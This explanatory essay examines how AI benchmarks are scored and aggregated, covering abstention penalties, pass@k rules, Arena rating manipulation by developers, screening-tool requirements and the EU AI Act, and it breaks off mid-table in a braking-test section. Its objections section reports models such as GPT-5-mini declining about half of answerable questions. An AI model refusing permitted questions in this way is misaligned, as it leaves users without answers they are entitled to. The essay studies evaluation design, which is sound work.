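To see how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards. The ten include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. So "I don't know" could still score below a partly invented answer.

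Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This metric doesn't discourage false answers either, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

### An experiment with four models

If most evaluations reward guessing, a method that reduces hallucination may appear to make a model worse. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with a method in which the model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without the method and then with it.

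| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalty 1, rubric not stated | Accuracy, open rubric | Penalty 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

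With penalty 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so readers can work out from the first two columns of scores how many wrong answers the method removed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while right answers fell by 10 percentage points. A developer who looks only at accuracy will see that loss and probably drop the method, even though it would have raised the scores of all four models at any penalty above about 0.53.

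The second column shows that penalizing errors reverses the ranking, even if the model isn't told about the penalty. The advantage of stating the rubric is that the method no longer lowers accuracy. But in the third column, the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, so abstaining made no sense and the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a second attempt helps, and is little evidence about abstention.

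Stating the rubric in the prompt also removes a distortion from accuracy scores. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 because the prompt told it to guess, so part of its deficit on the usual test came from declining to answer. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, by 21.8% to 20.2%, once both were told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering. The experiment did not test whether developers would adopt more such methods under open rubrics. That prediction is plausible, because developers often choose between versions by benchmark score.

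### Putting the incentive into training

A developer can also reward abstention directly during reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, and varied r. If a model's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1, which exceeds r when p is above (1 + r) / 2.

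| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite, 2 billion parameters: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen, 4 billion parameters: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

The first row matches the formula's prediction, since a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In the last row, Granite abstained on every question. This was close to optimal, because it scored 0.3 per question and the more selective behaviour in the row above would have scored only about 0.32.

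Qwen did better, but it still lost many right answers. Before training, with "I don't know" available, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both figures by 17 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the scores before and after training are nearly the same, at 38.1 and 37.7. With a penalty of 3, the score rises from −16.5 to 17.1 after training. Whether training improved the model therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The test used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

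Rewarding abstention failed on its own for open-ended mathematics problems, because Granite almost never said "I don't know" and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes gives. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% right and 54% wrong originally.

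They expected better results from a more careful version, which taught the model to abstain on the questions it had actually got wrong. It did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They suspect that about 60% of its training answers had become "I don't know", too many for the model to recover from.

### How a penalty changes the ranking of current models

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure both what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it doesn't know (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The rubric is only partly open to the model, because a prompt reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how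 much.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a ranking from around the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon also had a hallucination rate of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all questions that the model didn't get right. From these figures one can work out roughly how many questions each model got right and wrong, and rescore them at other penalties:

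| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Score with penalty 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with penalty 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 leads when the penalty is below about 0.54, and Carbon leads when it is higher. A user who checks every answer could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can't check should prefer Carbon. Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated a penalty of 3, so the last row may understate its score.

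Accuracy can also overstate how much a new version has improved. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers had both increased by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score didn't change.

The hallucination rate is a poor metric by itself. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

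At least one headline ranking now gives credit for abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its Intelligence Index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate 5%. This combination can lower a model's score when the model learns answers to questions it used to abstain on. Suppose a model gets 672 of 1,000 questions right and 238 wrong, and abstains on 90, which is close to Fable 5.1's record in September. If it learned the answers to ten of those 90, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 72.6% to 74.8%, because the rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that were answered wrongly, and there would be ten fewer of those questions with the same 238 wrong answers. Its contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 8.09 points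 to 8.08. Replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly would avoid this.

### Objections to error penalties

The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, so a fixed penalty of 1 can't suit everybody. An organisation that knows how much harm wrong answers do can set its own penalty. For example, if the energy supplier's model saves a minute of staff time by sorting a message correctly and wastes nine minutes by sorting it wrongly, then L is 9. If the model can pass doubtful messages to staff, it should sort only the messages it is at least 90% sure about.

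*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) proposes that public leaderboards publish scores at a range of penalties. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 using their published SimpleQA results. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on accuracy and with penalty 1, but fifth with penalty 2. Claude 3 Sonnet, which got 5.7% of the questions right and declined 75%, came first with penalty 2. A program that always abstained would have scored zero and beaten all eight at both penalties, because a model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. Ravikumar therefore wants leaderboards to also report the abstention rate.

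Some models already abstain too much in practice. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Ravikumar adds that a model may abstain more often for some groups, such as people asking medical questions in Swahili. He recommends comparing abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions across groups, at equal difficulty. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the model is less able to answer a group's questions correctly or just abstains more readily.

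Penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, contain errors. If each error caused the evaluator to mark a right answer wrong, a perfect model would score 93.5 on accuracy but only 74 with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer. Long answers are also hard to score this way, since a single reply can contain correct, false and hedged statements.

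Another objection is that developers have reduced hallucination without reforming benchmarks, by training models to be honest. Ravikumar accepts this but cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average, across 20 datasets. That average comes from only two pairs of models. Progress since then has been quick. When AA-Omniscience began in November 2025, three of 36 models scored above zero. A year later, the leader scored 54 on a version without the easiest questions. Models can evidently improve without benchmark reform, though a benchmark that penalises errors may have contributed to this improvement.

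The most serious difficulty is that users almost never state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a rubric are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Models do respond to the wording of the prompt. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions when given no rubric, and 1.5% when told that errors carried no penalty. The training experiment doesn't rule this problem out, because its prompts always told the model to answer only if certain.

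An evaluator can check for this by asking the same questions with and without the rubric and applying the same penalty to both sets of answers. If the model does much worse without the rubric, the company deploying it can state the threshold in the model's standing instructions so that users don't have to.

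## Combining scores across attempts, tasks and voters

An evaluator has to combine many scored answers into one number or ranking. Changing the rule for combining them can reverse the order of two models, even when everyone agrees on the score for each answer. The rule also determines which of a developer's improvements will raise a model's score or rank.

### One success or five in a row

Suppose an erratic model solves each of ten tasks half the time, while a steady model always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Each model makes five independent attempts at every task.

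| Rule | Score on a task with success rate p | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | p | 50% | 60% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 1 − (1 − p)⁵ | 97% | 60% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | p⁵ | 3% | 60% |

Which rule to use depends on what happens to the wrong answers. If a computer can check each answer, as with a formal proof or a program with thorough tests, the user can discard the failures and needs only one success, so pass@5 fits. Pass@1 fits when a person asks once and reads the reply. If the model issues refunds by itself, nobody picks out its best attempt, so pass^5 fits because it gives the chance that five customers with the same request all get the right result.

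Princeton University makes a similar distinction in its comment to NIST. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person, but not to work unsupervised. Princeton adds that a developer can work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. A company could have its staff do the four tasks that the steady model always fails and rely on the model for the other six, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic model.

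The rules also encourage different training. Suppose a developer can raise the success rate on one task by ten percentage points. Going from 0% to 10% adds 41 points to that task's pass@5 and almost nothing to its pass^5, while going from 90% to 100% does the reverse. Under pass@1, both are worth ten points. A developer aiming for pass@5 will therefore look for new approaches to tasks the model never solves, and will want the model's attempts to vary. One aiming for pass^5 will remove the last errors from tasks the model nearly always solves.

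An evaluator can't work out pass^5, the chance that a model solves a task on all five attempts, from average accuracy. A model that averages 50% on one attempt has a pass^5 of about 3% if it has a 50% chance of solving each task, but 50% if it always solves the same half. Adding more tasks doesn't distinguish these cases, so the evaluator has to run the same tasks several times.

### How consistent agents are

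*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind Princeton's comment, extended to 15 models released up to mid-2026. The researchers used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

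If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The steady model above would score 1. The erratic model would score close to 0 over many runs but would average 0.2 over five runs, so a five-run test makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

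Even so, consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. The researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where providers allowed it, so the variation came from other sources, such as tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability improved slightly over 24 months of releases, mostly on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

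The overall score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. It leaves out safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Safety is a separate limit that an agent has to meet.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict rule to easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

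The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on the lenient version of the family score, which requires at least one success in four tries, but averaged 85.8% on the strict version. Among the 12 models charted in the paper, the lenient score never fell below 98.5%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The lenient score therefore barely distinguishes these models, although they would differ greatly for somebody who needs the right answer every time.

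Part of the gap is arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of four independent questions correctly has an 89% chance of getting all four right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that errors compound in the same way when a model works in steps. At 97% per step, a chain of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds.

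Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the exam only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions are therefore harder for models than ordinary ones, and the exam doesn't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general. Models from other companies weren't used in this selection, so they may look slightly better.

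The mix of questions also matters. Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. A developer seeking a higher score would therefore work on vision first, which would do little for a company whose customers only send text.

### Weights decide which skills get investment

Any average over tasks sets a price on each skill. Suppose a benchmark combines mathematics and writing with weights w₁ and w₂, and a developer who spends x units of effort on a skill raises its score by a · log(1 + x). Each further unit then adds less than the one before, and the developer does best when the last unit spent on either skill adds the same amount to the total:

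w₁a₁ / (1 + x₁) = w₂a₂ / (1 + x₂)

Suppose a developer has ten units to divide between mathematics and writing and is equally good at improving both. If the two skills have equal weights, the developer puts five units into each. If mathematics counts for 75%, the developer puts eight into mathematics and two into writing. With that same 75% weight, a developer who is three times as productive at improving writing as at improving mathematics would put five into each, so the same weights can lead two developers to divide their resources differently.

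In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) use functions of this kind to model developers competing for the highest win rate. They note that, other things being equal, a skill is more valuable to improve when evaluators give it more weight.

Giving every benchmark equal weight still favors some skills over others. If three of ten benchmarks are mathematics competitions, mathematics counts for 30% of the average, whether or not anybody intended it. Tasks with a wider spread of scores also have more influence on how models compare. If models range from 20% to 90% on one task and from 80% to 85% on another, differences in their averages mostly reflect the first task.

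### Ranking models on many tasks

Evaluators can also avoid averaging scores and compare ranks. Suppose models P and Q take five tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 66 | 50 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

P has the higher mean, but Q has the higher median and wins on three of the five tests. Each test can be treated as a voter who ranks the models, so researchers have borrowed methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual rankings into a collective one. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if, against each rival, it does at least as well on at least half of the tests. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on each test, averaged across the tests.

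With only two models, Q's mean win rate is 60% and P's is 40%. A third model, R, scores 75, 75, 40, 40 and 40. It does worse than P on every test but beats Q on the first two. With R included, P's mean win rate rises to 70% and Q's stays at 60%, so adding a weaker model puts P in the lead.

Pairwise majority avoids this problem for any given pair, but it can produce a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. The mean has neither fault, but it lets a very high score on one test make up for poor scores on others, and makes little sense when tests use different units. HELM, a collection of language-model benchmarks, originally used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025 its organisers chose the mean score for a newer collection, because win rates depended on which models were compared and could change with tiny differences in scores.

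*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules by how easy they are to manipulate. For each model on a leaderboard, it calculates the smallest number of tasks the developer would have to include in training to put that model in first place. It uses the results of 22 models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, and of 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

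| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Training on the answers to a few subjects can be enough to close a gap in the mean. A model that trails the leader by 4 points on the MMLU average, which covers 57 subjects, needs 4 × 57 = 228 more points in total. If it scores 40% on its worst subjects, training on the answers can add 60 points in each, so four subjects are enough. Under mean win rate, the same gain counts only against the rivals that the model overtakes on that subject. Under the median, a gain helps the model take the lead only if it lifts a subject's score above the highest median among its rivals.

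Most models on a leaderboard are far from the top, so these figures are less informative about the strong models whose developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could come first under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is therefore the hardest to manipulate by this measure. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could come first this way under the mean, but only one could under mean win rate or pairwise majority, and that must be the model already in first place.

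Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task raises its score to 100% and doesn't harm the model elsewhere, so real developers would usually need more tasks. They also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, since standard software found the exact answer for both benchmarks.

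### Turning votes into ratings

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, describe how users' votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, become a ranking. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model j a quality Rⱼ and assumes that

P(j beats k) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rⱼ) + exp(Rₖ))

A computer then finds the qualities that make the observed votes most likely. With those qualities, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Arena rescales the result so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

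The top models on Arena have very similar scores. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model had a 58% chance of beating the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. A model with 5,000 votes against evenly matched rivals has a standard error of about 5 points, so neighbouring models can easily swap places by chance. Even so, Arena did not allow ties in its ranks at the time.

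If every pair of models receives the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, which is the same as ranking them by mean win rate, with users' votes in place of tests. The prompts users choose set the weights, and other models can change the order of two models, as R did for P and Q. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of other models on more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the other model whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies. Most models gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

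### Private tests and near-copies

Developers also benefit from private testing because the ratings are noisy. If the 27 Llama 4 variants that Meta tested were equally good and their ratings had standard errors of 5 points, the highest-scoring variant would be about 10 points above its true rating by luck, enough to gain about three places near the top.

Singh and colleagues showed the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted identical copies of a model and got different scores, so a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from luck alone. Submitting different versions of the model increased the advantage.

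Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how much selecting for votes can affect a model's rank. Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operator, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made this clearer and that it was updating its own policies. LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

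The operator also disputed parts of the study by Singh and colleagues, arguing that new votes after release soon remove a lead gained by luck. Fleisig and colleagues note that the extent of the problem is still debated. The operator has a good point about luck, and Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no advantage from luck if only votes cast after release count. But new votes can't remove an advantage that comes from real differences between the versions. If a company picks the version with the most charming style, voters will keep preferring it, whether or not it is more useful to people who need correct answers.

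Companies also get data from private testing. Singh and colleagues found that 61.4% of Arena's data went to companies with proprietary models. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 30% and then 70%, its win rate rose on an automatic benchmark that correlates closely with Arena.

Even without private testing, a company can release several near-copies of a model and have the best one represent it. Hays and colleagues simulated this, treating Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair of models, such as coding.

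Their remedy is to make each company rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models the company ranked above it. Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model and names one as its favourite. If the favourite gets 1,500 points and the other 1,510, both end up with 1,500. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. The company's best final score is always the favourite's own, so the extra copy no longer gives it a second chance at a higher score.

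Companies may still have a reason to misreport the order of their models. For example, a company might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the ranking of open models. It might list the open model first to keep an unlucky score for the closed model from lowering the open one's. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the company's order when there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

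The remedy does not address the manipulation that Fleisig and colleagues tested, in which copies of a third model help a favourite. Hays and colleagues assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, in which case an extra competitor changes little once there are plenty of votes. Real votes don't follow it exactly, because a model can do unusually well against particular rivals or on particular prompts.

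### Whether competition makes models alike

In the theory of Raman and colleagues, developers competing for the same votes build the same model when they are equally good at improving each skill. Lasting differences in what they do well can keep their models distinct, but shared weights on the skills can override those differences. In one example, two developers with very different technologies build models with almost exactly the same balance of strengths when two skills are weighted 35% and 65%.

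They then examined Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Models did become more alike in overall performance. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were behind. If a developer trailed the leader by ten more points in one category than in another, its next release typically gained about five more points in the first category than in the second.

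However, the developers kept some of their strengths and weaknesses. After adjusting for each developer's overall level and each category's difficulty, Raman and colleagues found that 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating suggested. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so the developers may become more alike. The data can't show whether the leaderboard caused any of this, since developers also learn from each other's research and compete for the same customers.

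### Putting cost beside the score

Five attempts take five times as much computation as one, so a model's pass@5 partly reflects how much computation the evaluator used. The same is true of a single attempt's score if the model can vary how much it reasons before it answers. Unless the amount of computation is reported with the score, readers can't tell a better model from one that was given more computing time.

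Suppose an expensive model gets 90% of tasks right at $1 each, and a cheap one gets 80% right at $0.10. On accuracy alone, the expensive model wins. On 10,000 tasks, it costs $9,000 more and avoids 1,000 errors, so it is worth the money only if an error does more than $9 of harm. The total cost per task is the price plus the error rate times the harm:

| Harm from one error | Expensive model | Cheap model |
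|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.50 | $1.10 |
| $20 | $3.00 | $4.10 |

If a computer can reliably check the answers at no extra cost, the user can do better by trying the cheap model on every task and sending only its failures to the expensive one. This costs $0.10 + 0.2 × $1 = $0.30 per task. If each model solves the same tasks every time it runs, the combination solves at least as many as the expensive model does alone. Users can't learn this from a leaderboard that shows only accuracy.

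Evaluators should measure the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts, because a model with a low price per word may write many more words. They should also report how much the cost varies. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' use of computation differed widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, and that for most models it became less predictable on harder tasks. A company that budgets for the average cost could therefore overspend on harder tasks.

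Testing a model at several levels of reasoning effort is also useful, since the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the task. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, so a user who mostly asks about pictures would gain little by paying for it. A leaderboard can also publish separate rankings for models below a given cost or response time, which gives developers a reason to improve cheap models that could never lead the overall ranking.

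## Writing requirements that cannot be met in the wrong way

A leaderboard that ranks cheap models separately has to set a price limit, and each model either stays under it or doesn't. Such a limit is a requirement. A metric gives developers some credit for every improvement, whereas a requirement gives them credit only for crossing a line. The developer's problem is then to choose a design x that will

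maximise v(x), subject to m(x) ≥ t

where v is what the developer wants, such as sales or speed, m is the metric in the requirement and t is the pass mark. If raising m costs money or lowers v, the best design has m(x) = t, and any further effort goes into v. Whatever is missing from both v and m can become as bad as the developer finds convenient.

Buyers often want a developer to stop at the pass mark. A company that needs replies within two seconds may gain nothing from replies within one, and would rather have the developer work on accuracy. A requirement becomes a problem when a developer can reach the pass mark by sacrificing something the requirement doesn't mention.

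### A screening tool that flags half the healthy

Suppose a health service requires a screening tool to catch 95% of cases of a disease. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill. The developer's model gives each person a risk score, and the tool flags everyone who scores above a threshold. Improving the model is expensive, so the developer instead lowers the threshold until the tool catches 95 of the 100 ill people. At that threshold, it also flags half of the 9,900 healthy people, or 4,950. The tool meets the requirement, but fewer than 2% of the people it flags are ill.

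| Tool | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's tool | 95 | 4,950 | 50.5% |
| Flags a random 95% of everybody | 95 | 9,405 | 5.9% |
| Never flags anybody | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| A useful tool | 95 | 495 | 95.0% |

The original requirement accepts a tool that picks people at random. Requiring 95% accuracy would exclude that tool but accept one that never raises an alarm. The health service can exclude every row except the last by requiring the tool to flag at least 95% of ill people and at most 5% of healthy people. A tool that ignores the patient's data flags the same share of both groups, so it can't meet both conditions. Moving the alarm level also no longer helps the developer's tool.

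The 5% limit could come from the number of follow-up appointments available. The useful tool sends 590 people for further tests, which a clinic with 600 appointments can manage. If the health service can compare the harm of a missed case with that of a false alarm, it can use the cost rule described earlier to set the balance between them directly.

The new requirement still has gaps. If five of the 100 ill people have a rare, aggressive form of the disease, a tool can miss all five and still meet the requirement by catching the other 95. If the service uses the tool where only one person in 1,000 is ill, the same detection and false-alarm rates produce about 53 false alarms for every true one, instead of five.

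### The pass mark and chance

A tool that catches fewer than 95% of cases can also pass a test on 100 ill people. If its true detection rate is 92%, it has an 18% chance of catching 95 or more of them. If the developer submits five equally good versions, each tested on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The health service can protect itself by accepting only results that a tool with a true rate of 95% would achieve less than 5% of the time. With 100 ill people, the tool then has to catch 99. But this also rejects most good tools, since one with a true rate of 97% would pass only 19% of the time. With 1,000 ill people, the pass mark is 962, and the 97% tool passes about 94% of the time. A bigger test therefore benefits developers of good tools as well as patients, but it costs more. If one person in 100 is ill, finding 1,000 cases means examining about 100,000 people,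 so the service would probably need stored cases as well as new ones.

A complete requirement could look like this, with the population taken from the deployment statement:

| Part | Entry for the screening tool | What could pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults aged 50 to 70 at routine checks, about 1% of them ill | A tool tested on hospital patients with advanced disease |
| Metric | Share of ill people flagged, confirmed by biopsy; a scan the tool can't read counts as a miss | A tool that gives no result for difficult scans |
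| Threshold and uncertainty | At least 962 of 1,000 ill people | A worse tool that had a lucky test |
| Side costs | At most 5% of healthy people flagged | The tool that flags half of them |
| Subgroups | At least 188 of 200 people with the aggressive form, good evidence of a true rate above 90% | A tool that misses this form entirely |
| Retesting | New patients after each update or change of scanner; at most two attempts a year | A tool that passes on its fifth try, or a faulty update |

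Each added condition makes a good tool more likely to fail by bad luck. If a tool has a 97% chance of passing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it passes in all ten only 74% of the time. The service should therefore set minimums only for groups in which a failure would change its decision, and collect enough cases from each.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The article doesn't set a minimum score or specify a metric, but providers must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used.

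Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit the risk that its biased outputs become future inputs. The article also covers attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes.

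Other articles supply more of the parts in the table. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions must, where appropriate, describe performance for specific groups of people. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But Article 15 sets no limit on false alarms. A provider could truthfully declare a 95% detection rate for the tool that flags half of healthy people. Whether the provider broke the law would depend on whether the tool's accuracy was "appropriate".

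This vagueness is reasonable because no single number could suit both exam marking and border control. The lawmakers left the detail to technical standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to finish by the end of 2026, and sent the first draft, on quality management, out for public comment. The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was further behind at that point.

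The Commission proposed postponing the law partly because the standards were delayed. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a buyer who wants a limit on false alarms will usually have to write it into the contract.

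### Emergency braking in the dark

In a car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking, sensors detect a person in the road and software brakes if the driver doesn't react. Testers usually send a dummy across a track in front of the car, and the requirement includes the dummy's clothes, the light and the car's speed.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that pedestrian crash prevention systems reduce such crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. The overall figure hides this failure, which matters because more than 75% of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

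IIHS responded by rating cars separately at night. Only four 2022 models earned the top rating in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, and the cars that received no credit slowed little or not at all in several scenarios. But the dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting in tests of three 2023 cars at 25 mph. Two of the cars already had night ratings, the highest for the Subaru Forester and the second-highest for the Honda CR-V.

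The table shows how much each car, with its headlights on low beam, slowed on average before reaching the dummy. 100% means the car stopped in time. The lit road had 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

| Car and road | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
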